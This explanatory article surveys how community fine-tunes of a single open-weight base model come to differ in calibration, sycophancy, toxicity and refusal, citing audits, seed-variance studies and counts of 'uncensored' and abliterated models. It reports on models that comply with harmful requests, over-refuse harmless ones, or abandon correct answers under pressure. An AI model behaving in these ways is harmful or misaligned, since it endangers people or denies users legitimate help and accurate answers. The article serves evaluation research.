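# Why community fine-tunes of one base model differ in honesty and safety

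## What is a community fine-tune, and how are its honesty and safety measured?

A community fine-tune is a language model that someone other than its original developer has trained further and published. A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep their weights private, but others, including Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and fine-tune it.

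One released model can have thousands of community fine-tunes. They all come from the same weights but can differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, how easily a user can talk them out of a correct answer, and which requests they decline. A person choosing among them usually sees a name, a size and a download count, which are poor guides to these differences.

### From base model to quantised copy

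A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. One example is Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that Alibaba published in September 2024. A base model does not reliably answer questions. It may follow one question with four more, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Nobody has yet trained it to refuse certain requests.

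Alibaba then turned the base model into a chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An instruct model follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers usually begin training one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They show the model example prompts with good answers and adjust its weights until it gives those answers a high probability. Some of the example answers are refusals, which is one way a model learns to refuse.

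After SFT, many developers train the model further on preference pairs, each of which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. For example, if a prompt asks for an opinion on a weak poem, one answer might name its faults and the other praise it. Training pushes the model towards candour if annotators prefer the first answer and towards flattery if they prefer the second. Developers can train on the pairs directly, as in DPO (direct preference optimisation), or use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores how good people would find an answer. The language model then writes its own answers, and a method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

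A community developer first chooses a parent, the exact checkpoint from which the new training starts. Someone who wants a model that comments on short stories could start from the base model Qwen2.5-7B or from its instruct version, and either fine-tune would be a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B. A fine-tune of the instruct model inherits its chat style and refusals, which the new training may then weaken. A fine-tune of the base model has no refusal training to lose and learns only what the new data contain.

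The developer then gathers the training data, which might be critiques by human editors, posts scraped from a forum, or thousands of examples written by a stronger model, called a teacher model. The fine-tuned model can pick up the teacher's habits along with its answers. The developer also decides whether to stop after SFT or add preference training, how many times to go through the data, how much to adjust the weights at each step, and which template to use (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's).

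Updating all seven billion weights takes expensive hardware, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A single weight table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent the change to that table with two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The developer can publish these added weights separately, as an adapter, or merge them into the full weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most generative models on the platform Hugging Face rely on these adapters, as do the great majority of people who adapt Meta's Llama 3.

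Merged and quantised models are two further kinds of descendant, and neither needs training. Merging combines the weights of related models. The simplest method averages them, so a weight that is 0.2 in one fine-tune and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3. A merge takes very little computation, and whoever makes it chooses the models, their proportions and one of several formulas. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits but about 3.5 at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. The weights have to be rounded, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Quantisation methods differ in the number of bits, in which parts of the model they leave at higher precision, and in whether they run sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most.

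If two fine-tunes of the instruct model are merged and the result is quantised, the final model is four steps from the base, and a different person may have taken each step. Hub users build models this elaborate. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included a model by the user DavidAU whose name had 15 hyphenated parts, among them "TURBO", "Cold-Fusion", "Heretic" and "Uncensored". The name apparently refers to a parent model (Qwen3.8-27B), several rounds of modification, the removal of refusals, and GGUF, a file format that people use to run quantised models on their own computers. The model had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-27B.

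Researchers call the published descendants of one base model its lineage. A model's recipe is everything except chance that determines the outcome of training: the parent model, data, method, settings and software. Two runs of the same recipe can produce different models because training shuffles the data at random and, with LoRA, starts some of the added weights at random values.

### The size and shape of the ecosystem

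Hugging Face is the largest public site for this exchange. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the most complete map of it, using metadata on 1.86 million models and the links between parent and child models to reconstruct their family trees. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and by late October Hugging Face put the number at 3,192,960. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the site took more than 1,000 days from the start of record-keeping in March 2022 to reach its first million models, and 335 days to add the second million. These totals include image generators, speech recognisers and other kinds of models, although text generation is among the most common tasks.

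In the 2025 map, for example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives. Eighteen were its direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and their descendants extended the tree to a fifth generation. Many families are shallower, with a popular parent and many direct children, but Laufer and colleagues also found chains of nearly 40 generations.

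They found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives across the whole site, but merges seem more common among language models. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used a July 2025 snapshot of the same ecosystem and looked at parents with the text-generation label. The records held 22,928 fine-tuning links, 11,594 merging links, 10,487 quantisation links and only 97 adapter links. The adapter count is implausibly low given how popular LoRA is, so the records probably miss many links. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) reports that about 60% of the 2,934 models with some lineage data on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, were fine-tunes or merges.

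All such counts depend on what uploaders declare. The Hub's field for a model's parent is called "base_model", even when the parent is an instruct model or another person's fine-tune. *modelDNA* (2026), which proposes to identify parents from the weights, describes this field as optional, unverified and often absent. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that uploaders had logged. The counts also depend on how a derivative is defined. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from the summer edition, with roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. The count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn edition.

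Most of these models have few users. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained the site's full download history and counted at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of downloads, and just 2,875 models accounted for 49.6%. Likes are even scarcer. Wu and colleagues looked at 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to hold a real model, and found that only 66,909 had two or more likes. A survey of every fine-tune on the site would therefore describe quite different models from a survey of the fine-tunes that people run.

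People also often run a version of a model published by someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage the big developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which publishes converted versions of other developers' work, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. If quantisation or repackaging changes how a model behaves, tests on the developer's original won't detect the change.

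### Calibration

An honest model would not invent sources, leave out a fact that the user plainly needs, or misreport what it has done. Researchers usually test these models for calibration and sycophancy, which capture only part of honesty. Both are practical measures because they rely on counts that anyone can repeat on many models with the same questions.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them has low confidence in its mistakes.

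To measure calibration, a researcher needs a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right, which the test usually provides. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence score can be the probability that the model assigns to the letter it picks. For a longer answer, it can be the product of the token probabilities, but this shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often correct for length. They can also ask the model to state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"), or look at behaviour such as hedging. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities may not help them.

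The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfect score is zero. The ECE doesn't show the direction of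 the gap, so a score of 0.10 could also come from a model that is too cautious.

The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If 80% of the answers at 60% confidence in the example were right instead, both bins would have a gap of 0.20, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.20. But if the researcher put all 100 answers into one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero. Comparisons between fine-tunes make sense only with the same questions and the same bins.

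A second weakness of ECE is that a model can score zero even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the original example is right 65% of the time overall, so it would have an ECE of zero if it reported 65% confidence on every answer. The Brier score partly fixes this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Reporting 65% on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.2275. Reporting 70% on the first 50 answers and 60% on the others also gives an ECE of zero, but the Brier score is slightly better, at 0.225, because the confidence separates the two groups.

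Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is about 0.55 in the original example, and it stays there if confidence in the 90% answers drops to 70%, even though that change removes the whole calibration error. A fine-tune can therefore leave AUROC unchanged while making ECE much worse.

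These measures are not hard to compute for tests with clear right answers. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and found that none reported calibration. Anyone who wants to know how fine-tuning changed a model's calibration will often have to measure the parent model too.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Researchers use the word for at least three behaviours, which need different tests.

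The easiest failure to score is giving up a correct answer under pressure. The tester asks a factual question, waits for the answer, and replies with something like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This reply contains no new evidence, so a model that answered correctly should keep its answer. If a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those 80 answers, its rate of giving way is 25%. The results for the 20 questions it first got wrong also matter, because a model that corrects most of them after the same challenge may be making sensible use of a second look. A model that never changes any answer passes the test even though it never corrects a mistake.

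Echoing opinions is harder to test, because there may be no correct answer. The tester asks the same question about, say, a tax proposal as a user who supports it, as one who opposes it, and as one who gives no view. The tester then measures how far the answer shifts toward the user's stated view.

Flattery concerns the user's work or character. To measure it, a tester can submit the same poem twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and have a person or another model rate the praise in each reply. Any extra praise for the poem when it is presented as the user's own is flattery. This comparison misses a model that praises everything equally, so testers also need to submit work they know is poor.

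These behaviours need not change together. Training on arithmetic could make a model keep its answers to sums when a user challenges them, yet still praise poetry as generously as before. A calibration test can also miss sycophancy. A sycophantic model may shift its confidence towards whatever the user believes, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but an ECE measured on questions in which the user expresses no belief will not detect that shift.

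### Refusal

Refusal is the main safety trait that people measure in fine-tunes, and it can go wrong in two ways. Harmful compliance is answering a request the model was meant to refuse, such as one for help with a poisoning. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. Test sets for over-refusal often use harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process on Linux.

A study that reports only one of these rates can mislead. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, but it is useless. If two fine-tunes each comply with 5% of harmful requests, but one refuses 3% of harmless requests and the other refuses 40%, a safety test with only harmful prompts would rank them as equals, although the second has merely become reluctant to answer. Similarly, when a developer advertises a fine-tune as more helpful because it refuses less, nobody can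 tell without testing harmful prompts whether it now distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately or has stopped distinguishing them.

Researchers also have to separate refusals from admissions of ignorance, because a simple count of unanswered questions includes both. "I don't know who won that match" is a sign of low confidence and should be assessed as part of calibration, while "I won't help with that" reflects a policy about harm.

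Researchers usually judge what a model is "meant to refuse" by the instruct model's behaviour or a published list of harmful requests. Many community developers deliberately reject that standard. Of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list in late October 2026, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, one of them an image generator. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal pattern that goes with refusing. High harmful compliance is intended in such models, but in a fine-tune for short-story criticism it would more likely be an accident. The accidental cases are more puzzling when trying to explain why descendants of one base model differ.

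Toxicity, a related measure that is easily confused with refusal, is the amount of abusive, hateful or obscene language in a model's output. Researchers usually score it with a separate classifier. A model can politely explain how to poison someone, which is harmful compliance with little toxicity, or it can refuse the same request with an insult. A study that tracks only toxicity after fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

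## How much do public fine-tunes of one model differ?

Some public fine-tunes behave almost exactly like their parent models. Others produce several times as much toxic text, comply with many more harmful requests, or refuse far more harmless ones. The evidence comes mainly from two audits, in which researchers downloaded fine-tunes from Hugging Face and gave them the same prompts as the developer's own instruct model. The 2024 audit measured toxicity, and the 2026 audit measured refusal. In both, a fine-tune's stated purpose predicted its behavior poorly.

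### Toxicity: the 2024 audit

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested 28 models for *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. The models came from six families, two each from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi. All were small, with at most about eight billion weights, and newer generations have replaced them.

Each model wrote up to 50 tokens in response to each of 2,400 prompts. A thousand of the prompts were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for toxicity tests. Another thousand came from the prompts in that collection with high severe-toxicity scores, and the last 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. A separate classifier scored every output from 0 to 1 for hateful or abusive language, and the researchers counted outputs that scored above 0.5 as toxic.

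One study compared six instruct models with two community fine-tunes of each, chosen from among the most downloaded, excluding quantised copies. Google's Gemma-2B-IT gave toxic outputs for 1.1% of the prompts (26 of 2,400). One of its fine-tunes did so for 6.7% (160 prompts), and the other, for customer support, for 2.4%. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave toxic outputs for 3.5% of the prompts, and its two fine-tunes for 10.0% and 3.9%.

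These are the largest gaps among the twelve community fine-tunes. The third large change was in an "uncensored" version of Llama-2-7B, which rose from 6.3% to 10.0%. The other nine stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their parent models, and four of them were slightly less toxic.

An abliterated version of Gemma-2-2B, also meant to refuse less, had nearly the same rate as its parent (0.8% against 0.6%), so that last result was less predictable than it looks. Toxicity and refusal are separate traits, and the test may have missed what the model's maker changed. The effects of language fine-tunes were also hard to predict. On the severe prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rate of 7.2%, compared with 5.7% for a German fine-tune and 10.2% for a Chinese one. Both differences held up in the researchers' statistical analysis, although neither fine-tune's overall rate differed credibly from the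 parent's.

Changes on different kinds of prompts can also cancel out in the overall rate. A second fine-tune of Llama-2-7B scored 6.0%, almost the same as its parent's 6.3%. But its rate on the severe prompts rose from 7.8% to 10.5%, while toxic outputs on the 100 prompts about gender fell from 15 to 3.

Hawkins and colleagues couldn't see exactly how the community models had been trained, so they also fine-tuned each of the six instruct models themselves, using LoRA on Dolly. Dolly is a set of 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks published to teach models to follow instructions, and it has no intentionally toxic content. The training made one pass through the data on a single modest GPU.

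| Model | Base | Instruct | Instruct after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose by at least 2.5 points in five of the six models. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B it returned most of the way to the base model's level, and in Gemma-2B it rose well past that level. Only Llama-2-7B showed no credible change. A later section covers why harmless data can have this effect. Five of the six fine-tuned models have "4bit" in their names, which suggests that training started from quantised copies, so quantisation may account for part of the change.

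The Dolly run shows that a fine-tune can become much more toxic even when nobody put toxic text in its training data, so a toxic community model wasn't necessarily trained on toxic text. The run doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning usually does this much damage, since the Dolly version of Gemma-2B was more toxic than either community fine-tune of the same model.

### Refusal: the 2026 audit

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) propose a way to repair fine-tunes that have lost some of their safety training. Their measurements of that loss before the repair are the most detailed public comparison of refusal among models descended from the same base.

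Their main sample has 14 checkpoints: nine from the lineage of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and five from that of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. (Alibaba uses the plain name Qwen3-1.7B for its instruct model and calls the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base.) They used 15 public benchmarks and combined the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

- Safety is 100 minus the rate of harmful compliance, averaged over five test sets.
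- Cyber is the same measure for requests to help with hacking and similar misuse.
- Acceptance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so a low score means a lot of over-refusal.
- General is accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Three language models judged each response by majority vote. The table gives the change in points in the first three scores, relative to the developer's instruct model. A minus sign means the model did worse.

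| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B lineage** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | untuned base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | content safety | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
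| Abliterated | refusing less | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B lineage** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | training on harmful dialogue | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | checking text against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
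| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | calling software functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

One of the four Qwen fine-tunes was 13.5 points less safe than the instruct model, and another was 18.5 points safer. Because the gains and losses largely cancelled out, the four were on average only 0.7 points safer.

The oddest row is Aegis-SFT-DPO. Its maker trained it on a safety dataset from NVIDIA, yet it is 14 points less safe than Meta's instruct model. This is probably because it started from the untuned base model instead of the instruct model. Its model card, *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, lists the base model as the parent. It is about 3 points safer than that parent, so the training helped a little.

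The training could hardly have helped much. The model card lists 500 examples, 400 for SFT and 100 for DPO. With the listed settings, SFT takes about 100 steps. The card also lists 100 warm-up steps, during which the software gradually increases the size of each adjustment, so SFT was over by the time the adjustments reached full size.

At least one other row has the same problem. Han and Takahashi measured how far one weight table in each model was from the same table in the instruct model. The distance was 18.3% for the untuned base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, but no more than 3.8% for the other five. So code-instruct probably started from the base model too. If so, it scored 14 points higher on safety than its parent after training on programming exercises, four times the gain Aegis-SFT-DPO made after training on safety data.

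The main result depends on the choice of reference model. Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for eight Llama fine-tunes, but one of the eight is the untuned base model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Excluding Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct as well leaves five models that probably started from the instruct model. These lost only 0.9 points on average, ranging from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 6.2. Much of the apparent damage from fine-tuning in this lineage is due to the inclusion of models that never had Meta's safety training.

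A user who downloads Aegis-SFT-DPO still gets a model that is much less safe than Meta's instruct model. That is the right comparison for choosing between the two, but not for working out what the fine-tuning did.

### Safer, or only more reluctant?

Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest safety gain in the table, from 64.0 to about 82.5. Over the same training, its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 46.4 to about 16.8. When asked for the date of birth of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied that it couldn't provide that information. It seems to have become more reluctant in general. On a test made up only of harmful requests, it would have ranked as the best of the twelve fine-tunes.

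Vikhr-Instruct is a better candidate for real improvement. Its score rose by 6 points on safety and almost 12 on cyber misuse, and it accepted harmless requests about as often as before, although its general score fell by 5 points. Its model card describes no safety work.

All four Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than their instruct model, by 9 to 30 percentage points. Most of the Llama fine-tunes refused about as many as theirs, and two accepted clearly more. The lineages may differ because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct accepted only 27.4% of harmless requests in this test, which left much less room for its fine-tunes to accept fewer. That rate is low partly because the test sets consist of harmless requests that look alarming. Han and Takahashi also gave every model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling it to refuse anything unsafe, which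 may have made all of them more cautious than in ordinary use.

A low safety score doesn't always mean that the model gave harmful help. On HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks, the judges are instructed to count any response that does not clearly refuse as compliance. When Aegis-SFT-DPO was asked for messages encouraging teenagers to take drugs, it produced an unrelated instruction about reading a user's profile and sending an email, which the judges recorded as harmful compliance. It answered the Pikachu question with a question about the next full moon, which counted as accepting a harmless request. Base models tend to ramble in the same way, which may account for part of the safety gap between them and instruct models.

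### Larger models

Han and Takahashi repeated the test on four fine-tunes each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. In the 8B group, safety ranged from 13.3 points below the instruct model, for a programming fine-tune, to 11.9 points above it, for NVIDIA's content-safety model. In the 27B group, it ranged from 6.4 points below to 1.6 above. The narrower range could easily come from which models the researchers picked, since each group had only four fine-tunes, made for different purposes. It might also mean that fine-tuning changes safety less in larger models.

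Across all the sizes, the programming fine-tunes came closest to showing a consistent pattern. All four were less safe than their instruct models, by 3.1, 4.1, 13.3 and 13.5 points. However, code-instruct, which had the smallest drop, probably started from the base model. The 27B programming model also sometimes produced strings of punctuation and digits, and the judges recorded at least one of these as harmful compliance.

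Names can be misleading for models of every size. One developer fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset called "sft-harm-data". Neither lost much safety (the Llama model gained 3 points), but compliance with harmless requests fell by 19 to 20 points in both. Both also refuse in the same style, omitting the apostrophes in "I'm" and "can't". Despite its name, the dataset apparently contains many refusals.

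*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) includes a comparison at a larger model size. Sokhansanj was studying models altered to refuse less, and for reference he also gave 50 unsafe prompts to five unaltered models. Four complied with 18% or less of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39%. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers written by its own much larger R1. Alibaba's instruct model of the same size was among the four that complied less. Although DeepSeek also releases its own models, here it was an outside developer fine-tuning another company's model. Nothing suggests that it meant to make the model less safe.

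### Models published to refuse less

Some fine-tunes comply with harmful requests because their makers wanted them to, so an average that includes them is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning increases compliance by accident. Sokhansanj tested 20 such models, mostly with 14 to 70 billion weights. They complied with 80.0% of his unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the five unaltered models. Size made no systematic difference. Compliance varied among the altered models, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the most compliant model answered nearly every prompt.

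Han and Takahashi found much smaller differences for such models. The abliterated version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 1.9 points of safety, the one for Qwen3.5-27B lost 6.4, and an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 points higher than its instruct model. Han and Takahashi used a system prompt with instructions to refuse, even for these models, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies. The studies also used different prompts and judges. Sokhansanj mostly used direct requests, and he checked his automated judge against his own ratings of 300 responses. The two almost always agreed on whether the model had complied. His figures are therefore the better guide to what these models do when a user simply asks, though they compare groups of models rather than each model with its own parent.

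Three teams have tried to count this population on Hugging Face:

| Source | Period covered | Models or repositories found |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | up to 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |

The totals depend heavily on how researchers search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, reported more of them in August than Sokhansanj found in September, even though the number on the site was growing. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored", but also for "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean a model's refusals were changed.

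The newest count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is the most useful because it separates originals from copies. A keyword search and a crawl of known producers found 17,727 candidates, which a language model sorted, rejecting about 30%. Of the remaining 12,360, only 3,471 were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges and 178 were datasets. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

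The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj identified were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site at the time. They had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. There are still enough of these models to distort a small sample. In the 2024 audit, Hawkins and colleagues noticed that many of the most popular fine-tunes were made either to work in other languages or to refuse less.

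### How far the samples reach

Neither audit can show how much a typical fine-tune differs from its parent. Hawkins and colleagues chose popular models, but downloads varied widely within their sample. The twelve community fine-tunes together had about 64,000 downloads in the month before the study, and the Chinese version of Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 41,263 of them. The Gemma fine-tune with a toxicity rate of 6.7% had 276.

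Han and Takahashi started with 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters from four small lineages and selected a varied set by hand from two of those lineages. They favoured models with informative cards and deliberately included some unsafe ones. They say that their averages describe the sample, not the population. Most of the models in both audits are very small by current standards. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 16.9 out of 100 on the general tests, although random guessing would earn about 25 on the four-option questions that make up half of that score. A model this weak may fail to follow a test's format, and its changes in behaviour may not carry over to larger models.

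The grading adds further uncertainty. In a check of 275,966 responses from patched copies of the same models, Han and Takahashi's three judges all agreed on only 22.4%. Differences of a few points between two fine-tunes may therefore reflect the judges more than the models. The gaps of 13 to 30 points are harder to explain this way.

Almost no comparable evidence exists for honesty, and none of these studies measured calibration or sycophancy. Models in a lineage could vary as much in those two traits as they do in refusal, or much less. Most evidence on these traits comes from models that researchers trained themselves, which can show what a training recipe does but not how often people on Hugging Face use it.

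## How much of the difference is chance or measurement?

A gap of two or three points between two fine-tunes is almost no evidence about how their makers trained them. Running the same training recipe twice can produce a gap that size, and so can rewording the instructions to the model that grades the answers. Gaps above about 15 points are much harder to attribute to chance, unless the recipe occasionally fails outright.

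### Training the same recipe twice

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data. Changing only the seed shows how much two models can differ when their training recipes are otherwise identical.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured variation in harmful compliance in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on Dolly and Alpaca, two general sets of instructions and answers, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). Every checkpoint answered the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model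 always picks the most probable one.

The Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly varied the most, complying with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. In all four combinations, fine-tuning raised the average compliance rate substantially above the parent's, so chance doesn't explain the overall effect. But chance can easily obscure smaller effects. A higher temperature raised average compliance in the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have found the opposite.

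The paper describes the parent models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base models. If the links are right, some of the increase may come from models learning to answer questions at all. This would not affect the spread between seeds.

Other teams have found smaller spreads in harmful compliance. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on three tasks in a row and repeated one task order with three seeds. With no safeguards, harmful compliance was 75.3% for a Mistral model (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 41.0% for a Llama model (2.5 points). Training had a far larger effect, lowering the Mistral model's refusal rate from 72% to 15%, averaged over three task orders.

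Over-refusal seems to vary more between training seeds than harmful answering does. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three Qwen3-8B recipes over 12 epochs. Seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 2.3 points in harmful answers, but by up to 8 points in over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark. Sushi-Coder's 9-point drop in acceptance in the 2026 audit is barely larger than that 8-point difference, while the other three Qwen fine-tunes dropped by far more.

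The only evidence on sycophancy is slight and comes from *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a Turkish chat model with 151 million weights. One test checks whether the model resists a wrong number that the user states. Three seeds of one recipe resisted in between 21 and 29 of 36 cases, or 58% to 81%. On helpfulness, the same three runs spanned six points, nearly as much as the last fourteen checkpoints from every recipe the developers tried. Results from such a small model on 36 cases are weak evidence about larger models, but they give no reason to assume that sycophancy varies less between seeds than refusal does.

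The error bars that studies usually report reflect the limited number of test questions. They treat the model as fixed, so they leave out variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran its recipe with new random seeds and found that the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling questions. It had been comparing recipes on the assumption that a rerun would give the same score.

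### Recipes that sometimes fail

Three or five runs can show ordinary variation but will often miss a rare failure. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine models on four amounts of data and ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times, for 2,124 runs. The task was to decide whether an answer to a question was hallucinated, meaning made up. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70; guessing scores 0.50.

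One recipe trained RoBERTa-large, an older text model with 355 million weights, on 2,000 examples. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them scoring near the level of guessing. The mean was 0.884, but almost no run scored close to that because it averages good models with useless ones. If the 47 successful runs averaged 0.97, the failed ones must have averaged about 0.55. More runs would make the mean more precise, but it still wouldn't show how often the recipe fails.

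Of the 36 recipes, 27 had a mean of at least 0.70, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than a tenth of their runs. Five successful runs are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable, because a recipe that fails 37% of the time will still succeed five times in a row about one time in ten. To show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails no more than 10% of the time, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure.

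These models are classifiers that output verdicts, so their failure rates don't carry over to chat fine-tunes. The seed also determined which training examples each run drew, which adds variation that a fixed dataset would not have. The study's closest equivalent to a chat model was a Qwen3-14B recipe for writing short answers from a passage, which averaged 75% exact matches over 59 runs. One run scored below 30%, six scored between 50% and 70%, and the rest scored 70% or higher. Rare collapse therefore seems possible in larger models that write text, but these results don't show that a fifth of community fine-tunes are failed runs.

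A training recipe's failure rate matters to anyone who wants to reuse the recipe or draw a conclusion about it, though someone who downloads a checkpoint and tests it thoroughly doesn't need to know the rate. Choi and colleagues also surveyed model cards and found none that reported a failure rate.

### Temperature and prompts

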